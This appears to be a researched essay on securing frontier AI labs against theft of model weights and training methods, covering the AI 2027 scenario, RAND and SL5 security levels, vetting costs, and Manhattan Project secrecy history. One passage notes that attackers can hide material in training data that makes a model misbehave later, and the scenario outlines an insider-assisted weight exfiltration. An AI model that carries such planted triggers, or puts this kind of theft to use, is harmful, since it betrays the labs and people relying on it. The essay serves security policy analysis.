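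In the scenario AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and the Chinese lab DeepCent is six months behind the US lab OpenBrain. Chinese spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets, but they expect only one chance to steal a model's weights, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They must either take the current model or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Using an insider's login, they copy small parts of the model from about 25 servers and get all of it out in under two hours.

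By August, DeepCent is two months behind. It is working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much compute. The proportional rule would put it three months behind after six months. The actual gap may be smaller because a spy sends OpenBrain's designs to China for most of that time. The Americans then catch the spy and tighten the chip controls, so DeepCent has to train its own models.

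The scenario also shows how much hardware an automated workforce needs. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its next model and 25% for experiments. A thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute would need 60% of its own compute to run as many copies and 250% to match the experiments.

In the story, the theft greatly reduces the American lead but doesn't put China ahead. Such a theft can still make the race more dangerous by affecting how Washington behaves. Officials in the story have heard that AI might go rogue, but they believe they must keep developing stronger systems or lose catastrophically to China.

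These results follow from the authors' assumptions. Dean (2025) explains the security assumptions in *Security Forecast*. He based some of them on anonymous polls of security professionals. He placed leading American startups such as OpenAI at level 2 on RAND's scale at the end of 2024 and expected them to reach level 3 in 2026. He estimated that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even if the government made it a top priority.

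Dean thought methods would be much harder to protect than weights. He assumed that by 2026, about 2,000 employees would have access to the leading American company's most important recent secrets, and that 1% of them, or about 20 people, would be leaking to China, either as spies or under pressure. He considered a lab's defences to have failed if a tenth of the month's most valuable 10 kilobytes of information got out. By his own figures, that is two billion times less data than a model's weights (1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes), though he described it as about a million times less.

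The assumption that China succeeds in stealing model weights only once limits it more than any of these. If Chinese spies could copy each new model as OpenBrain finished it, DeepCent would stay nearly level with OpenBrain no matter how slow its own research was.

### When theft would be decisive

Theft matters most when the thief has nearly everything else it needs:

| | Theft could be decisive | Theft would probably only help |
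|---|---|---|
| Thief's compute | Close to the leader's | A small fraction of the leader's |
| Access to the lab | Spies keep getting new models and methods | Spies get one copy |
| Gap without theft | Years, or months during very rapid progress | Months during ordinary progress |
| What follows | Superintelligence soon brings a military advantage | Countries gain power slowly as their economies adopt AI |

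Stolen methods don't replace chips either. A Chinese rival that stole every method from an American lab with ten times its compute would still be at a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Theft could decide the race on its own only if the rival already had about as many chips as the American lab.

In late 2026, China had far less compute than the United States, and its public models were months rather than years behind. Under those conditions, a single theft of weights would probably help China but not decide the race. American chip sales to China could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States exported 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year. An H200 computes at least as fast as an H100, so the sale would raise China's estimated 2025 stock from about 2 million H100 equivalents to 5 million or more. If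 nothing else changed, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have a quarter. After a year with a stolen automated researcher, the thief would be six to nine months behind instead of eight to eleven.

A theft could be much more dangerous if Beijing also put most of its chips into one project. China would then be close enough in compute for a stolen automated researcher to keep it within a few months of the United States, and an American pause for safety could put China ahead.

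A thief can also do great harm without winning the race. One copy of a model that is unusually good at hacking could help an intelligence agency attack foreign networks, using far less compute than developing a successor would. CAISI's tests suggest that hacking is one of the areas where a stolen American model would add most to what China already has.

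## Whether the labs can be locked down, and at what cost

No leading lab has publicly claimed that it could stop a determined intelligence agency from stealing a copy of its best model. Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to adopt good commercial security immediately and then, with the government's help, build defences against a state willing to spend billions of dollars and employ thousands of people to steal AGI.

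### Measures a company could take at once

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner models the first stage on how Google protects its customers' data and how trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets. But many trading firms pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, while their knowledge loses its value. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on this, because they have their headquarters in California, which generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

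A trading firm can also notice a theft, because a strategy earns less once a rival copies it. In April 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy. The defendants denied it, and the case settled that December. An AI lab, by contrast, might not notice for years that a Chinese company was using its training method.

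Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways of learning a lab's methods, drawing on advice from 20 specialists. The specialists thought even amateurs could use some of them, such as finding exposed passwords or approaching former employees, because these depend more on the lab's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about human contact, including employees who talk too freely at conferences and social events.

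The researchers believe labs can start on the first three of their five levels immediately. At level 2, a lab shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it and has proper procedures for departing staff. At level 3, it divides its secrets into formal compartments, bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research, and uses software to flag unusual employee behaviour. It also restricts copying and screenshots, which might have stopped Linwei Ding from pasting Google's files into a notes application. Finally, it keeps outsiders from seeing in through the windows, a problem Aschenbrenner complained about.

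RAND recommends that labs first keep every copy of their model weights on a small number of monitored servers. At SL3, it adds copy-resistant software and a rule that more than one person must approve any sensitive operation.

### Security against a state

Aschenbrenner admitted that he was no expert on the second stage and referred readers to RAND. Since then, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has been trying to turn RAND's highest level into something a lab could build. The three proposals are broadly similar:

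| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | RAND's SL5 (2024) | Task force draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated data centres, including those that serve customers | Complete isolation, except for models in public use | Isolated network with separate enclaves for weights |
| Staff | Security clearances, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave | Supervised access for everyone | Private vetting in five tiers, two people always present |
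| Workplace | Secure rooms for all research staff | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | Windowless, shielded rooms for anyone on the network |
| Suppliers | Extreme scrutiny of all hardware | In-house or extremely reliable sources only | Inspections, approved suppliers, security built into chips |
| Testing | Constant attempts by the NSA to break in | Search for unknown flaws, eight independent layers of defence | Tests of code before it can touch the weights |

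The task force's draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assumes an attacker with up to 1,000 experts, $1 billion and several years. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but their participation doesn't commit their companies to adopting it.

Under the draft, a lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights of its most dangerous models would stay in enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in the enclaves. A physical limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights very slow even if every other defence failed. Researchers would try out new ideas on the wider isolated network, where the rules would be looser.

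Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that a spy can use to reconstruct data. The drafters therefore want the enclave's machines surrounded by shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

Labs can't yet buy some of these protections. The drafters want AI chips that protect a model even when an intruder controls the computer they are plugged into. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on that computer's main processor for this, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Engineers have to design these features into a chip before manufacturing starts, so labs must ask for them years in advance.

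Incoming data is another unsolved problem. Labs need outside text and code to train their models, and an attacker can hide material in that data that makes a model misbehave later. The drafters want labs to hold all incoming data in a separate area and screen it, but they acknowledge that nobody can reliably detect a sophisticated attack of this kind.

A lab also can't isolate a model completely while selling access to it. RAND made an exception for models in public use and called for new hardware to protect them. Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's leaders, asked in the talk *Security* whether a lab at SL5 could serve customers at all. The draft partly avoids the question by concentrating on labs close to automating their own research, which might earn more by using their best models internally than by selling access to them. Such a lab could still sell weaker models.

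RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The task force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its drafters think private companies can build much of the system, but they don't know whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 faster.

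Some experts told RAND that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If the second group is right, even Aschenbrenner's full programme would only delay such an operation.

### Where the labs stand

Aschenbrenner's best evidence of poor security in 2024 was weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 of its own scale. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published that May, labels level 0 "Status quo" and describes it as industry-standard security, such as two-step logins and basic access controls. It does not say outright that Google was at that level. Aschenbrenner's reading is natural, and *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the label the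 same way. But "status quo" could also mean the industry's normal standard.

Google equated its level 1 roughly with RAND's level 3, the standard for stopping criminal gangs and insiders. A company at Google's level 0 could therefore have been at RAND's level 2. That is well short of what it would need against China, but better than what Aschenbrenner called "only the most banal and basic measures".

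Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures, while others were well behind. Her estimate was informal, but she worked closely with people in lab security.

Anthropic made a more specific public statement that month, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. The company designed these protections to stop criminals and most other attackers, but said it did not expect them to withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes types of security control but does not place the company on RAND's scale.

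Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well the industry should protect different models. For a model that could greatly help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, Google recommends SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once it can replace any of Google's own AI research teams at a similar cost.

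That last model would be the automated researcher whose theft Aschenbrenner feared most. China would probably make stealing it a top priority, so protecting it would call for SL5 rather than SL4. Google chose the lower levels partly because it expects tighter security to slow innovation. It also says its actual security may often be better than the levels it recommends.

Google allows itself to go below these levels if its security at least matches that of other companies with similar models. It argues that one company's precautions do society little good if a thief can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. This is the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner described, in which each lab can point to its competitors' weak security as a reason not to improve its own.

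The timetable is also tight. The task force cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and its own target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, the model most worth stealing could arrive before the defences designed to protect it.

### How much research would slow

Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as an example. The specialists who have written about the trade-offs give no percentage of their own, but several evidently expect a larger slowdown at the highest security levels. Thiergart thinks the strict compartmentalisation typical of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" at AI labs, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

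The burden on researchers increases sharply with each of the levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for protecting methods:

| Level | Largest operation it should usually stop | Examples of new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 professionals, several months, $1 million | No personal devices for research, formal compartments |
| 4 | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, remote work only from approved places |
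| 5 | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | No remote work, living quarters on site, no one in two top compartments |

The rule that no one may belong to two compartments could especially hinder AI research, because researchers often combine ideas from different projects. Specialists mostly agreed about what these measures would cost, but disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them. People with intelligence backgrounds thought shielding and soundproofing were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

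Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab could not protect a model's weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Such a limit could hurt safety research more than other work, because safety researchers often need to examine and retrain the most powerful model available to find out how it might fail.

A simple calculation shows how much slowing down would be worthwhile. Suppose American and Chinese labs start level, and the Americans could stop all theft for the next two years. Without that security, China would get every American method after a fixed delay. The table gives the largest slowdown that would still leave the United States with as long a lead as it would have had without security:

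| China's own pace, compared with American labs at full speed | Theft takes 3 months | Theft takes 6 months | Theft takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Half as fast | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Three quarters as fast | 13% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle cell, for example, a 25% slowdown would mean that American labs made 18 months' progress in two years while China made 12. The lead would be six months, the same as if the Americans had worked at full speed and China had stolen each advance six months after it was made.

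A 10% slowdown is worth accepting in six of the nine cases. But China's own pace has to include what it learns from published papers and distillation. DeepSeek's rapid progress with R1 suggests that the lower rows may be more realistic, where even a modest slowdown could lose more than it saved. The calculation leaves out other reasons for security, such as keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists.

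The task force's plan would reduce how much security slows research. Labs would construct the buildings and order the chips now, but turn on the full restrictions only when a model needed them, ideally within six months. Until then they would spend money but lose little research time. Still, researchers used to talking freely would have to change their habits quickly.

### Researchers from abroad

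American AI depends heavily on people who grew up elsewhere. The research group MacroPolo found that, among researchers at American institutions whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Thiergart guessed that about 70% of the technical staff at Elon Musk's company xAI were East Asian, but even if she was right, that doesn't show how many were foreign citizens.

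US security clearances are normally open only to American citizens, and Thiergart thinks the clearance process is too slow for AI companies. A government project that required clearances for all research staff could lose many of its best people, and some might go to work for the rival country. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

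The China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, is a more recent warning. Many of its cases, but not all, concerned academics accused of hiding ties to China when they applied for grants. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in December 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the law against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted.

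Prosecutors won some important cases, including one against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine technology. But they dropped charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no bias in its decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In a later survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

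This record counts against judging people by their origin, but not against vetting them. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, which can also pressure an employee's relatives in China. An employee in that position may want their employer to watch for such pressure and offer help.

Even good vetting will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Dean assumed for *AI 2027* that 20 of 2,000 employees with access to important secrets were leaking them to China. On those numbers, a test that caught 80% of the leakers and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would pick out 16 leakers and 99 innocent employees. If the workforce resembled MacroPolo's sample, excluding everyone who had studied in China would be far worse. The lab would lose 760 people, at least 740 of them innocent, and would still miss any leaker who had studied elsewhere.

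A lab can do better by limiting what any one person could steal. The task force's draft requires the same kind of background disclosure from all staff, with closer checks for those who have more access. It also requires two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. That would hinder a spy of any nationality, even one the lab doesn't suspect.

### What outsiders could still see

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check what a lab was doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman study how arms inspections can also expose military secrets. In their account, an agreement is possible only if inspectors need to see less than the inspected country can safely reveal.

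One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed most of its banned weapons but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this, partly because it feared that the United States would use their findings to attack the regime. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War.

To make sure that a lab wasn't training a model forbidden by an AI treaty, inspectors might need to look at its code and learn its methods. They would also see where its most important machines were, which would be useful to anyone planning the kind of attack described in *The Manhattan Trap*. But good security could sometimes make inspection easier. If nobody can carry a model out of a secure enclave, a lab has less to fear from letting a foreign inspector into the building.

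Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, worries about secrecy even without a treaty. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that if a company builds AGI in secret, only a few insiders will judge whether the system is safe. They will be under pressure to move fast, and most of the world's experts won't have the information to correct them. He adds that if the system obeys its makers, those insiders could gain enormous power before anyone else knew.

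Aschenbrenner's programme would increase this danger, since he wanted information kept in strict compartments and leakers threatened with prison. Government oversight could replace some of the lost scrutiny, but officials racing China might also prefer not to hear bad news.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate security from the control of criticism. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

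The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A lab needs to control what its staff tell even well-meaning outsiders, because evaluators can leak secrets too. But the managers who enforce such rules may also be the people whose decisions an evaluator would criticise. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 had raised the same problem. Stricter secrecy would make such disputes more common and harder for outsiders to judge.

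Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their security measures, starting at level 2. An employee with a safe channel for reporting a concern has less reason to leak it. Reports would have to go to someone outside the company's management, such as a vetted inspector, for the channel to help with complaints about managers.

### Partial measures

A lab can make theft much harder without reaching SL5. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should usually stop, but only a handful of the kind it takes SL5 to stop. To steal from a lab at SL4, China would have to use one of those few operations, with a budget up to 100 times larger than the more common kind. Weaker states and criminals would probably be unable to steal anything.

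Limits on outgoing data may be the least disruptive way to protect weights, because they don't affect most researchers' work. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful. A lab could find out which view is right by trying the measure on one model before it has to protect an automated researcher.

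Labs can protect methods selectively. The broad idea behind a new model often becomes obvious once the model is on sale, as it did with o1, so extreme measures to hide it would achieve little. Training details may stay valuable for longer. A lab could closely vet and monitor the few dozen people who need to know them, and apply lighter rules to the rest of its staff that would still catch someone like Ding.

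Labs can also tell the public what their systems do without revealing how the systems work. Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed in 2024 that companies disclose dangerous new abilities before release, the goals they train their models to follow, and their reasons for thinking the models safe. None of this requires publishing weights or training methods. Disclosing a new ability could still alert a rival that it was possible, so a lab might give the most sensitive details only to vetted evaluators.

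Competition would still discourage any one lab from paying for better security. Thiergart suggests that the government offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach SL4 or SL5. Both would help a company that needs large data centres, and could make up for some of the speed it lost by tightening security.

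## What the atomic bomb precedent shows about secrecy

Aschenbrenner ends his security chapter with the story of a few physicists who kept a result secret in 1940. He believes this prevented Nazi Germany from getting the atomic bomb, and it is his main historical evidence that one unpublished result can decide a technological race.

### The graphite story

Both sides wanted to build a nuclear reactor, which can turn natural uranium into plutonium for bombs. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, starting a chain reaction. In natural uranium, the reaction continues only if a substance called a moderator slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier kind of hydrogen.

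Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, kept urging his colleagues not to publish anything that might help Germany. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recounts how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who was studying reactors at Columbia University, to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figures to check his result against, so they chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner calls this "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort".

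He took the story from Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Much of it comes from Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist in the German project, who blamed Bothe after the war. Fermi did withhold his result, but it is much less certain that this made a difference.

### What the Germans knew

The wartime figures look different in the light of modern measurements, as Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) show in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. The table gives absorption in millibarns, a measure of how readily an atom captures a neutron:

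| Material and source | Absorption |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Heisenberg's prediction (1939) | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Fermi's secret measurement (1940) | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe's measurement (1941) | 7.5 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.2 |
| Bothe's German graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite of 1942, corrected | 4.1 |

A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8. Bothe's result, which had a margin of error of 1, was so close to this limit that he ruled graphite out.

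Bothe had underestimated the effect of boron. A boron atom is about 200,000 times as likely as a carbon atom to capture a slow neutron, so seven boron atoms per million are enough to more than double graphite's absorption. Bothe's graphite, the purest that Germany made in bulk, contained about that much. He burned some of it and tested the ash for impurities, but much of the boron had escaped during burning. The same missing boron puzzled Fermi that month.

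Aschenbrenner's version depends on the Germans never correcting the error, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, largely explained it within three months. In April 1941 he reported that boron might account for the difference between Bothe's measurement and Heisenberg's prediction. The German army's reviewers accepted in February 1942 that Bothe's sample had contained boron and that pure carbon probably absorbed less than he had measured. They still rejected graphite because they thought nobody could make it purer in practice.

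The Americans had better raw material. They made their graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and found an exceptionally pure supply in Pennsylvania. Germany stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke. If Fermi had published, the Germans might have suspected boron contamination a few months sooner, but they would still have needed purer graphite.

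One exchange of letters supports the older story. In 1947 a former director of the Siemens graphite works told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that the director was probably right. Fermi's figures might have prompted someone to ask. But Park and colleagues suspect the director was thinking of purification by heat, which removes many metals but leaves boron.

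The secret wasn't exclusively American. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Soviet physicists correctly worked out how well graphite would serve as a moderator and published their findings in an American journal in 1940, but the Germans apparently didn't notice. Ord accepts that a faulty measurement misled the Germans, but his example shows they could miss a useful result even when it was in print.

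Heavy water was also a reasonable choice. By Ord's figures, a heavy water reactor needed only one or two tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needed about 50. The historian Mark Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, calls the story of Bothe's decisive mistake a myth. He argues that the Germans chose heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway could meet their initial needs fairly cheaply. But the choice left them vulnerable, and the Norwegian resistance and Allied bombers later stopped production there.

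By then the German army had made a more important decision, which was not to build the factories that a bomb would require. It had not needed superweapons while it was winning quickly, but in the winter of 1941–42 it faced a long war and asked its scientists when they could deliver a bomb. They said it would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army kept the research going in laboratories, and Germany put spending on the scale of a bomb program into rockets instead.

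In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, Reed (2025) also blames poor coordination and infighting, and thinks the chance of a German bomb was always remote. He rejects Walker's claim that in mid-1942 nobody in Britain or the United States understood bomb physics comprehensively either, but he agrees that the Germans were far from a weapon. Fermi's secret was at most a small part of the reason Germany didn't build one.

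### Better cases for secrecy

Szilard's earlier campaign, which failed, is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. In early 1939 Szilard and his friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to delay publishing work on chain reactions. To make this fair, Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret*, researchers would still send their papers to journals, which would record who had made a discovery first but wait to print the papers.

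Leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not. The French doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and research money to rivals who published. On 22 April they reported that a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, according to Ord, Germany held a secret meeting about the possibility and soon started a military project. Joliot's team had undone the restraint of all the other laboratories, and Aschenbrenner fears the same will happen among AI labs.

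The idea of using plutonium in a bomb shows how much the value of a secret can depend on the rival. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had the idea in May 1940, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish it. A German physicist reached the same conclusion about two months later, using research published abroad. The Soviets did not learn of it for nearly three years, until their spies found out about the American work in 1943.

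### Spies at Los Alamos

By 1943 the United States was designing its bombs at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico with guards, fences and censored mail, but Soviet agents still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American who had joined the laboratory at 18, independently passed on information about the same bomb.

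Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both spied mainly out of political conviction. A rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when Italy and the United States went to war. It would have let in Hall, who was born in New York. An AI lab that excludes Chinese-born researchers instead of limiting what each employee can take could likewise lose good researchers and still hire spies.

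David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design, and the Soviets tested a bomb of their own design two years later. Haydn Belfield gives the spies more credit in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), writing that the Soviets caught up within four years of the war only because of espionage.

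A shortage of materials also delayed the Soviet programme. According to World History Encyclopedia's review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the main bottleneck was finding uranium rather than discovering how a bomb worked. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. If he was right, the seized uranium saved about as much time as all the spying did by Holloway's lowest estimate.

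A year or two is the lead that Aschenbrenner wants America to have in superintelligence. If a rival could use an AI lead as quickly as he expects, saving that much time could decide the race. However, America's four-year nuclear monopoly did not give it control over the Soviet Union, though its early arsenal was small and superintelligence might give a much greater advantage.

Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, saw another problem with secrecy. In a September 1945 letter to President Truman, quoted in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he warned that Russia would gain considerably from American research through espionage, while the United States would learn little from Russia's. Keeping scientific secrets from Russia would also mean keeping them from most American scientists. Aschenbrenner makes a similar complaint about AI labs, joking that they share their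 methods with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. However, he wants tighter security, whereas Bush proposed exchanging scientific knowledge and working towards international control.

### What silence gives away

Secrecy can itself alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make, that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He found none, and saw that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to urge Stalin to start a Soviet project.

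His letter may not have changed Stalin's mind, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British work. But he had guessed correctly, and Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue. They gave another in August 1945, when their government published a report meant to separate what scientists could discuss from what they had to keep secret. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

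An AI lab that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject could give away its plans in the same way. Rivals already know the labs' overall goal, so they would look for clues about which method was working, or whether a lab had a much stronger model than the ones it sold.

### The race against a German bomb

Belfield takes a different lesson from the same history. Many of the scientists who built the American bomb believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany had decided against a full bomb programme by mid-1942. Belfield thinks the American project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. He fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China, and wants them to look for strong evidence of a rival project before they support a crash programme.

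Secrecy makes it harder to correct a mistaken belief about a rival's progress. In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned that Germany had no bomb programme left to deter, and he resigned. According to the account Belfield quotes, officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling his colleagues why. Ord finds it surprising that the United States and Britain seem to have done so little spying on the German project, since fear of it was a main reason for their own.

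One commenter accused Belfield of hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield agreed that starting the American project was defensible. But he thought accurate information would have been valuable by 1942 or 1943, and noted that the work continued even after the Allies learned the truth about the German program. Another commenter objected that Belfield had chosen two mistaken races, the atomic bomb and the missile gap, and had said little about cases where governments underestimated a rival. American intelligence, for instance, had expected the first Soviet bomb to take a decade. Belfield replied that he meant his examples as a warning, not as proof that most races are imaginary.

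His argument weakens the case for a new Manhattan Project much more than the case for secure labs. The Allies were wrong to think that Germany was close to a bomb, but the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, was spying on them.

### Where AI differs

Some of this history applies well to AI. Soviet leaders expanded their programme immediately after Hiroshima, once they knew for certain that an atomic bomb worked. DeepSeek similarly learned from OpenAI's release of o1 that reasoning models worked. Physical resources also matter in both cases, since a Chinese lab with an American training method still needs chips, much as the Soviets needed uranium.

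The comparison is weakest for model weights. Spies could give Moscow a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and they tested their first bomb four years after receiving Fuchs's description. By Ord's figures, scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while about 80% went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, so a country that stole the design saved little of the expense.

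A thief who steals a model's weights also gets the result of the expensive training. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis receiving a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. This is a better comparison for weights than his graphite story, though it leaves out the chips needed to run the model. It also understates the value of a copy, because a thief can run a model repeatedly or use it to help build the next one, while a bomb can be used only once. The Soviet experience is therefore a better guide to the theft of methods, and may greatly understate what a country could gain by stealing weights.

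Los Alamos also had no customers. The American government paid for the whole project and had to hide its central secret only until it used the bomb, about three years after the main effort began. AI labs compete for investors and sell access to their models, so they can't work in complete secrecy until they finish.
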